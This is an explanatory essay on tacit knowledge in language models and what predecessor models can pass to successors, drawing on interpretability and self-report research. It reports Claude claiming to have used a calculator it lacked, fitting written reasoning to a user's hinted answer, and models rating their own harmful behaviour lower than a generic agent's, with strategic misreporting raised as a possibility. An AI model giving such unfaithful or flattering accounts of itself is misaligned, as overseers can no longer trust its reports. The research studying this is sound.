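# Tacit knowledge in language models and the limits of passing it to a successor

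## Tacit knowledge and the ways one AI model passes things to the next

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person or system shows in practice but cannot put into words well enough for someone else to act on. The term comes from the study of human skill and now also applies to language models. These programs learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, and developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out research tasks. Developers replace these models every few months. The older model, the predecessor, has usually learned a good deal that nobody wrote down, and the newer one, its successor, has to take over the work.

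A model can do a task one way and describe another. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one, and adding the tens. A successor given only that explanation would still learn to add, because the school method works, but it would not learn the method its predecessor uses. Most skills have no textbook method that a successor could learn instead.

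Which of a model's skills can pass to a successor, and by what route? The possible routes are written text, examples of the predecessor's output, its internal states, and its weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves).

### From human skill to neural networks

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summarized tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by writing that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but cannot say how. Gilbert Ryle had already distinguished knowing how from knowing that in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that skill cannot consist in consulting rules, because applying a rule well is itself a skill, which would require consulting another rule, and so on without end.

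Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational knowledge is what people could state but have not, because it is secret or because nobody noticed that the other party needed it. Somatic knowledge depends on the body. Physicists can write down the mechanics of riding a bicycle, but the equations will not keep a beginner upright. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there, as drivers learn the unwritten rules of a city's traffic. The bicycle example shows that a description can be true and still be useless to the person who needs the skill. Articulating a competence therefore means stating it well enough that a reader who lacks it can act on the statement.

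None of this settles whether a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connection strengths are its weights, can have tacit knowledge at all. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that it can, building on the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule when it stores the rule and looks it up, as older expert systems did. It merely conforms to a rule when its behaviour fits, whatever goes on inside. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs, for example, may fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. Willard Quine had raised the same difficulty in 1970 against Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know a grammar they cannot recite. Quine objected that many sets of rules fit what speakers say,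 and asked what makes one of them the set that guides speakers.

Davies's answer was to look inside, and he set three conditions. Take a network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

- Its inputs and outputs must mean something (semantic description).
- Inputs with a common meaning must run through a common mechanism, so that one internal component handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, however phrased (causal systematicity).
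- Those inputs must share some property that steers them to that mechanism (syntactic structure).

A network that had memorized each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail the condition of causal systematicity. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart because altering the common component changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while altering one memorized sentence changes only one answer.

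Davies himself thought that neural networks with distributed representations do not meet the requirement of syntactic structure. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern shifts with context. The "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and the "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" produce different patterns that share no single property. Budding replies that requiring a shared property is too strict. Language models convert words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and place words of similar meaning near one another. Budding holds that this nearness is enough to send similar inputs down the same path.

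The main evidence comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They first corrupted the model's internal activity until it lost the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They then rewrote one such module so that it linked the Eiffel Tower with a different city. The model gave the new location in response to paraphrases as well as to the edited sentence, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. We would expect this pattern if the answers came from a common mechanism rather than a memorized list.

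The edits did not always spread to paraphrases, though, and they sometimes disturbed other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well, which weakens the inference that a fact is stored where an edit to it succeeds. The reply to Davies also relies on these edits. Budding infers largely from the paraphrase results that neighbouring vectors share a path, so one line of experiments supports two of the three conditions. Budding's dissertation of November 2025, *What do language models know when they know language?*, examines two methods of this kind and finds preliminary evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge. It seems safe to conclude that, in at least one model, some facts have a common cause inside the network.

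Davies counts GPT-J's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris as tacit because an observer cannot read it off the network without a lot of interpretive work, even though GPT-J can output the fact. The question of succession depends on what the model itself can output in a form that another could use, so it needs a slightly different sense of "tacit". Davies's account still helps because it distinguishes taking over a competence from matching it on the cases somebody happened to try. Two models can agree on every tested sentence and differ on the next one, so fidelity, the closeness of the successor's behaviour to the predecessor's, has to include untested cases.

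### Why a competence goes unstated

A model may leave a competence unstated for any of four reasons, and the remedy depends on which of them holds.

A model may have no access to the procedure it uses. Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks like such a case. Lindsey and colleagues described the procedure in two lines, but the model's own explanation did not draw on the process that produced the sum. In such cases, an outsider with the right instruments, or with enough of the model's answers to study, can sometimes describe the procedure.

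Or there may be no short statement to find. The network that memorizes each landmark sentence separately is the extreme case, since a full description of what it has learned is just the list of sentences. A model's sense of which of two correct sentences reads more naturally may be closer to such a list than to a rule, made up of thousands of small regularities, each with its exceptions. Budding allows for a stronger possibility, that some structures guide behaviour but cannot be described in terms of meaning, even in principle. Nobody has settled whether language models contain such structures.

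In other cases, the vocabulary lacks a word for the concept. Budding notes that a specialized vocabulary can describe some structures that everyday words can't. Chess players use the word "zugzwang" for a position in which a player must move but every available move makes things worse. A teacher without the word needs a paragraph to explain each such position, and the pupil may never notice that the paragraphs describe the same thing. How briefly something can be stated therefore depends on the words available. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a competence can't be stated briefly or just lacks a word until somebody coins one that works.

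Finally, a model may be able to state what it knows but have learned not to. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on growing a dangerous pathogen. Strictly speaking, such withheld knowledge is not tacit, though it is close to Collins's relational kind. It belongs here because a refusal, a gap in knowledge and an inability to explain can look the same from outside.

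The kind of knowledge a model leaves unstated matters, as does the reason it is unstated. A fact, such as the location of a tower, fits in a sentence. An accurate description of a skill, such as finding the fault in a large program, may not be enough to teach it, as Ryle argued. A disposition is a tendency to act one way when several are possible, such as asking before deleting files, admitting doubt or flattering. Dispositions are often easy to name but hard to specify. The instruction "Be candid", for example, does little to determine what a model will do when candour and tact conflict. The experiments on GPT-J concern facts, which are the easiest of the three to write down, so applying their result to skills and dispositions is an extrapolation.

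### Where a model keeps what it has learned

A model's lasting competence is stored in its weights, of which GPT-J has about six billion. Training starts from a set of initial values, called the initialization, and adjusts them step by step to improve the model's predictions. While processing an input, the model uses its weights to compute temporary numbers called activations. Meng and colleagues restored activations to find which ones mattered for recalling a fact, and changed weights to alter the fact.

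The first long round of training on general text produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights again. Another method takes less compute. It leaves the base model's weights as they are and trains an adapter, a small, detachable set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour on some task. Text that a user gives the model changes its activations while the model is reading it, but leaves the weights untouched. Even a model that follows a handoff note very well will therefore need the note again in each new session.

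### What models contribute to their successors in 2026

Models already do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they are merged. In one research project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, compared with about 23% for two human researchers working for a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

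Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

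After an 11-week outside assessment, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

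OpenAI's figures are more uneven. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A November update with the same main title estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks in writing code for inference, the running of finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays the caveat that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited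 every core idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people, but for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant.

Models also supply training material, grades and advice. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, from 2022, a model criticized and revised its own answers, and the revisions became training data. A model also chose the better of two answers, and those choices were used as a training signal. When Anthropic rewrote the constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave, it asked earlier Claude models for comments.

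A model can help build its successor without passing on its skills. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. Such work keeps training on schedule, but it doesn't teach the next model to find such flags. To gain that skill from its predecessor, the successor must receive a written account of the method, training examples that record the work, or numerical values taken from the predecessor.

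### The four routes

| Route | What the predecessor supplies | How the successor takes it in | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Handoff notes, criteria, explanations | Reads it while working, or trains on it | The whole message, in ordinary language |
| Example outputs | Answers, code, records of work, grades, probabilities over possible answers | Trains to reproduce them or to earn high grades | Each example, but not everything the successor learns from the set |
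| Internal states | Activations from particular inputs | Receives them directly, or trains to match them | Numbers that need interpretation |
| Weights | The whole model, a part of it, or an adapter | Starts from them, or has them added to its own | Numbers that need interpretation |

Training on example outputs includes distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Grades belong in the same row because they are also outputs of the predecessor, and they can reflect a preference that the predecessor never put into words.

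Whether a transcript counts as text or as an example output depends on how it is used. If the successor reads a transcript of Claude finding the faulty flag to learn the method it describes, the transcript is text. It is an example output if a developer adds it to ten thousand others and trains the successor to produce more like them. Through this training, the successor can pick up habits that none of the transcripts mention.

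## What models can and cannot report about behaviour they have learned

A model can pass on to its successor in words only what it can report. Researchers test how much a model can report by measuring what it does, asking it to describe that behaviour, and comparing the two. The result depends heavily on whether they ask for a method, a rule, a simple verdict, the name of a habit or a forecast.

### Adding 36 and 59

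Claude 3.5 Haiku's sum of 36 and 59 is an unusually clear case, because researchers could see the model's method as well as its description of it. One path estimates the size of the total, treating the numbers as roughly 36 and roughly 60 and getting a result near 92. The other works like a memorized addition table for single digits, and from the 6 and the 9 it gets a number that ends in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

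The model's explanation describes the school method of carrying the one, which is not the method it used. Anthropic's researchers traced the calculation again in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same two paths, so being asked had not made the model switch to the school method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to do the arithmetic itself without such hints, and it develops its own strategies. On this account, nothing in training makes the explanation match the method.

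The model's explanation that it carries the one also leaves out how widely it uses the skill. The component that handles "6 plus 9" was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. When the researchers replaced that component with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Other models don't seem to add the way schools teach either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with a "Clock" algorithm. But Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method for checking such things captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few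 dozen words. It was therefore not feasible to check a model's account of a week's programming this way.

### Stating a rule the model already follows

Researchers had to find out how the model actually did addition before they could check its explanation. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* by choosing the rules themselves. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, contains 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". In one task, a model is given strings of five words or digits, each labelled true or false, and has to label a new one. In another, it is given labelled strings and has to identify the rule, either by choosing between two candidates or by writing it out.

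Because other rules might fit the same labels, the researchers altered the strings in 15 ways, for example by misspelling the key word or replacing "cat" with "gato", and checked whether the models still labelled them correctly. On its three best rules, the largest GPT-3 labelled 99% of ordinary strings and 90% of altered ones correctly, but could write out the rule only 7% of the time. On its own three best rules, GPT-4 labelled 100% of ordinary strings and 93% of altered ones correctly, and could write out the rule 72% of the time.

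They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on ten rules until it labelled more than 90% of both kinds of string correctly. When asked to write out the rules, it scored 0% on all ten. They then held back each rule in turn, trained the model on correct explanations of the others, and asked it to explain the missing one. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten and exceeded 15% on only one. It did better at choosing between two candidate explanations, and after similar training it beat chance on nine rules.

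These results are dated. The researchers had finished most of the work by June 2023, and the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests that the failure reflected those models more than models in general. High scores are also ambiguous, as Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge. The model can see the labelled strings when it states the rule, so it may work the rule out from them without drawing on whatever it did when it was labelling. This would be a serious objection to a claim that models can introspect, but it matters much less for a handoff, because a successor can use a correct rule wherever it came from.

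Psychologists have long distinguished people's ability to use a rule from their ability to state it. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) cites Arthur Reber's 1989 work on rules that people learn implicitly and cannot afterwards state. It also reports that some models learn logical rules from examples about as well as human participants do. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) adapts human experiments with invented languages for models, using one set of questions about whether a sentence is correct and another about the patterns behind it. Both models and people showed more implicit knowledge of one of two invented grammars than of the other. A gap between judging and explaining therefore does not show that a model has failed to learn.

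### Preferring the right sentence and picking it when asked

Most speakers of English know that "many details remain to be worked out" is right and "many details remains" is wrong, but few could state the full rule. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) therefore tests whether models can tell right sentences from wrong ones, without requiring them to state the rule. It uses 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages, each pair made up of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs by a single inflection. The direct test compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences, without asking the model a question, and counts the model as correct if the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability. In the other test, the model reads both sentences and has to choose one by answering "1" or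 "2".

Chen and Jumelet call the difference the inarticulate gap:

inarticulate gap = direct accuracy − accuracy when asked

A model that scores 95% directly and 80% when asked has a gap of 0.15. The gap is defined for post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, but it was also measured in base models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the gap changed with model size.

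| Gemma 3 version and languages | 1 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 languages with the most text online | 0.473 | 0.070 |
| Post-trained, the same 7 languages | 0.228 | 0.038 |
| Post-trained, the next 38 languages | 0.198 | 0.044 |
| Post-trained, the 36 languages with the least text | 0.035 | 0.047 |

The fall from 0.473 to 0.070 is the most striking, but it is the least informative about hidden knowledge. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions, so a small one may fail just because the format is unfamiliar, and Chen and Jumelet treat this row as a baseline. The post-trained models show the same trend on a smaller scale. In the rarest languages, the gap is small because even the largest post-trained Gemma 3 has little knowledge to leave unstated. It scores only 62% on the direct test in those languages, where guessing would give 50%.

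Model size doesn't fully explain the gap. The largest Llama 3 model they tested, with 8 billion weights, has a gap of 0.219 across all 101 languages, while Gemma 4's is −0.062, meaning it did better when asked. Part of the reason is that post-training cut Gemma 4's direct accuracy from 85.6% to 76.1%, while its accuracy when asked fell by only two points. A negative gap can therefore reflect damage to the direct score as well as skill at answering. A model that picks sentence 1 may also be unable to say why sentence 2 is wrong. Even a model with no gap could therefore be useless as a teacher of grammar, and these figures probably understate how much of their knowledge models can't put into words. The figures also cover only agreement, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it.

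### Models that name their own habits

Fine-tuned models have given more encouraging results. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to have a habit could describe that habit without being trained to. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reused three of that study's settings. One model learned to prefer gambles to safe payments, and another to write insecure code. A third played a game in which it had to get the other player to say a certain word, such as "ring", without using the word itself. The researchers then asked the models about themselves, for example whether they write secure or insecure code, and counted how often the answers matched the learned behaviour.

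Another experiment tested how small a change could produce this. An adapter alters a grid of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns by adding the product of two smaller grids. In a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, these are a single column of *d* numbers and a single row of *k* numbers, so training sets *d* + *k* values instead of *d* × *k*. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, that is 8,000 values instead of 16 million. With one such adapter in a single layer, models gave fitting answers 100% of the time about gambles, 85% about insecure code, and 66% and 56% about the two versions of the word game. A much larger adapter spread over every layer did no better on gambles, slightly worse on code (82%) and somewhat better on the word game (72% and 68%).

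Bozoukov and colleagues could also replace the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. The best vectors did as well as the small adapter. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and a vector from one setting produced answers that fit the other only 10% to 22% of the time.

This makes the success look less like self-examination. A single small change that pushes a model towards gambles may also push it towards the word "risk" when somebody asks what it prefers. The report would then be true because the habit and the description have a common cause, even if the model had never observed its own choices. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that such models may be taking on a persona for a particular context. It is risky to expect equally good reports about habits that nobody has deliberately trained into a model,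 even if a reader of this report may not care how it came to be true.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A stricter test is whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider with the same evidence would not. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict, without writing out any reasoning, some property of an answer they would give, such as its second character or whether it would favour wealth. At first the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

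The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour and GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, to predict Llama's behaviour from the same number and mix of examples. Llama's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points. When further fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match, though the new training included no facts about how it now behaved. Binder and colleagues take these results as evidence of introspection, meaning that a model's reports depend partly on its own state and not only on evidence available to outsiders. Researchers dispute whether models have this privileged access. The skill was narrow, since models failed when the prediction concerned a long output such as a story, and training in self-prediction didn't help on related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

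Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they behave in a certain way and under what conditions, which is information a handoff note would more plausibly contain. They tested nine models from six laboratories, three of them with reasoning switched both on and off, on nine public evaluations. One evaluation measured, for each subject in an exam, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions followed the differences between subjects perfectly, and 0 that they didn't follow them at all.

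Given only a description of the situation, models predicted their own behaviour with an average correlation of 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted it would give way 0% of the time in every subject. Showing the models the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general", made from the same questions, matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The average of *other* models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better, at 0.35.

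Low scores would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. Models did behave nearly alike on some evaluations, but on those that tested whether agents obey a policy, most of the measurable variation was specific to the model. Even so, when Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers matched the model that gave them barely better than they matched the others (0.27 against 0.25). They conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general, a subject their training text covers at length. Asking about "you" did make the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent in the same situation.

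Larger models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the tests could have missed a small improvement. The tests also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know what it has learned from one that strategically misreports it. This problem is more serious for models trained to conceal something.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues asked models about one answer to one prompt, and a model may compute that answer, or enough of it, while it processes the question. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, however, that a rate of behaviour across hundreds of situations exists only as a policy in the weights, and that no single run of the model represents it. They also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict themselves on the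 kind of question they had trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their new reports partly described how they had behaved before it.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes shows the procedure the model follows. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, for example, its written steps matched its internal computation, which used the square root of 64 as an intermediate step.

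Anthropic's researchers also gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation. In another version, the user mentioned getting 4 as the final answer. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, then presented that as the cosine it had computed, in what looked like ordinary working.

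The researchers confirmed the difference by changing the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the written reasoning ended at whatever number the user had suggested, but in the square-root problem the model kept getting 8 for the square root of 64 regardless. This check needs no access to a model's internals, so developers can run it on any model, but only for influences they already suspect. Because the researchers chose these cases with a clear expectation of what they would find, the results show that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but not how often this happens.

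Reasoning hasn't closed the gap in self-description either. In Blandfort and Pawar's 2026 results, models' direct reports about themselves changed little when reasoning was switched on. Two of three frontier models got better at predicting their own behaviour when shown the exact questions, but their predictions about AI agents in general improved similarly, which suggests that they were reading the questions more carefully. Reasoning also changed the behaviour that the models were trying to predict. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its own record with reasoning on but refused it with reasoning off.

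### What a successor can use

Suppose a model accurately writes "I take risks" in a handoff note, and its successor must choose between a certain $45 and an even chance of $100. The successor can't tell from the note how favourable a gamble must be, whether that threshold changes when the stakes are a thousand times higher, or whether the habit extends from money to deleting files. An explicit rule would settle such cases. For example, another model could follow the rule "Take the gamble if its average payoff is more than two-thirds of the certain sum", and a person could check it. The questions put to the models fine-tuned on gambling choices required only a word or a number from 0 to 100, so even perfect scores don't show that a model could supply such a rule.

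Sometimes it is enough for a model to name the behaviour it has learned. Someone who reads that a model writes insecure code can decide not to train the next one on its programs, without knowing which flaws they tend to contain. A name may also be enough if the successor already has the disposition available and only needs to know which one to adopt. But a name is not enough to pass on a skill, because a reader who lacks the skill can learn very little from its name about what to do.

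A procedure can also be useful without being the one the predecessor uses, as the school method of addition shows. The working for the invented cosine isn't useful even as a lesson, because its steps don't lead to the answer without the user's hint. What the successor needs therefore depends on the purpose of the handoff. Any sound method will do for getting sums right, but matching the predecessor on untested cases requires an account that is true of the predecessor, which is where self-description has done worst.

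A record of a model's behaviour may be better to pass on than the model's opinion of its own dispositions. Blandfort and Pawar gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, the measured records of the models under test, and it predicted their behaviour in other conditions with a correlation of 0.28. When the tested models used the same records to predict their own behaviour, the correlation was 0.19.

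## Which internal states of a model can be put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces an instrument that shows which words a model is ready to say, and uses it to study which of the model's computations it can report. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage whose lines all end at about the same column, it can end its own lines there too. This requires keeping track of how many characters a line holds, but no number appears among the words the model is ready to say while it is only continuing the passage. When someone asks for the count, numbers appear at twenty places in the passage and the model answers "46".

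### The Jacobian lens

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it holds one long vector, and each layer in a stack reads that vector in turn and adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed grid of numbers converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next. It is therefore easy to see from the final vector what the model is about to write. The earlier the layer, the less reliable this conversion is, because later layers have yet to transform the vector.

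The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates the missing transformation:

1. Take the vector at a middle layer and calculate how a tiny change in it would alter the final vector, at that token and at every later one. Mathematicians call the table of these rates of change a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 sample texts.
3. Multiply a new activation by the averaged table, apply the model's own final conversion, and rank the tokens by score.

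In symbols, with *h* for the vector, *ℓ* for the layer and *t* for the position:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts and all t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

Here *W* is the grid that converts vectors into scores, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

Averaging over many texts matters most. In a single text, a small change to an activation might make "Paris" more likely only because the text asks about capitals. Over a thousand texts, these effects largely cancel out, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model say a word at some later point if the context calls for it.

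The lens assigns each token a direction in the model's activation space. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, some mixture of these directions could reproduce almost any activation, so saying that the model's activity consists of such mixtures would be uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of mixtures that use only a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They acknowledge that this limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it matches the number of directions they typically found active at once. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Its contents become readable about a third of the way through the layers, and the next word of output replaces them in the last few.

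### What goes through the J-space

The researchers picked these directions for their effect on the model's words, so it would be unsurprising if they also affected what it reports. A harder test compares them with the rest of the model's representation of the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activation when a user asked about a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

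They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport or a country, and name it, and swapped its choice for another while it was working. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other part, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5% of trials. That figure fell to zero when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

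The J-space also carries reasoning steps that the model does not write out. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those layers changes the answer to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

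Swapping a word in the J-space affects some tasks but not others. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens showed the word "Spanish" during all of these tasks, so a word can be present in the J-space without the task depending on it.

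Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. The model stayed fluent, and even under the heaviest suppression it did about as well as before at judging sentiment and grammaticality, finding an answer in a passage and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, and its performance on translation, summarization, analogies, sonnets and a simple cipher fell below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

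The results for simple recall were mixed. Performance held up on multiple-choice questions, many of which test recall, but not on trivia questions without options. Perhaps recognizing a fact needs less of the J-space than producing it, though the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two. Performance on arithmetic word problems also held up much better when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the written working, which holds intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to carry.

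### Whether the rest is tacit knowledge

One could read these results to mean that the model can articulate what runs through the J-space, and that the remaining 90% or more is its tacit knowledge. The line-breaking example seems to fit this reading, because the model uses a count that it has not put into reportable form.

But the model gives the count as soon as somebody asks. A number can therefore be outside the J-space because no prompt has required it yet, so its absence shows only that the model isn't reporting it now, not that it can't. Nor is a task inexpressible just because the model can still do it with the J-space suppressed. For example, the model can still judge the sentiment of a review well, and it gives that judgment as a word.

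The lens can also name only concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction planted in a text that a model reads) shows up as two separate words that a person has to put together. A concept spread over many tokens may not show up at all, even if the model uses it constantly. The "zugzwang" problem therefore applies to the lens too, and some of what appears to lie outside the J-space may simply have no one-token name.

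A replication on a Chinese model offers some evidence for this worry. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, includes one from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind. His team applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, they found tokens meaning "what does it mean". When they pushed the model's activations away from those tokens, it tended to miss the ambiguity. For example, when told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, it praised eggs as breakfast instead of explaining the pun. Nanda calls the finding preliminary and suspects that English-language models have similar states that single tokens can't reveal.

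Even a perfect lens would show only the values a model is working with, not the procedure it applies to them. When Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appear in order in the J-space. Nothing there describes how the model multiplies 21 by 2. Although the intermediate results are available to report, the method is as unstated as it was for 36 and 59. Tasks that use the J-space therefore also depend on tacit knowledge, so dividing the model's activity into an articulate part and a tacit part puts the boundary in the wrong place.

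Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose work inspired the study, describe a similar limit in people. In their theory, the brain runs many specialized processes without awareness, and information becomes conscious when a shared "global workspace" makes it available to all of them. They think the J-space closely resembles this workspace in several ways, including its selectivity and its role in flexible reasoning. But they add that human introspection works mostly for slow, step-by-step thought, and that people often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect the J-space has the same weakness, citing the mismatch between how a model adds and the explanation it generates, though they consider this insufficiently documented. They also note that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a model lacks within a single pass through its layers.

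Patrick Butlin and colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies possible consciousness in AI, accept less of the theory. They find strong evidence that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but are not convinced that these form one connected system. Perhaps the states useful for arithmetic and those useful for fiction become reportable by separate mechanisms, and the lens groups them because it detects links to future words. If so, reading one kind of state successfully would be little evidence that the others can be read.

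Nanda's replication also had mixed results. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on Qwen's reports, the multilingual results replicated, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. He thinks the failures may be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a less capable model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so those trials could not show that Qwen used the intermediate step. He is still persuaded that models keep intermediate results in this kind of working memory.

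A model can also fail to report a state that is available for report. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the opening of Sonnet 4.5's answers so that the model appeared to choose an option it had earlier rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option. A predecessor writing a handoff note could likewise leave out an objection that it was able to put into words.

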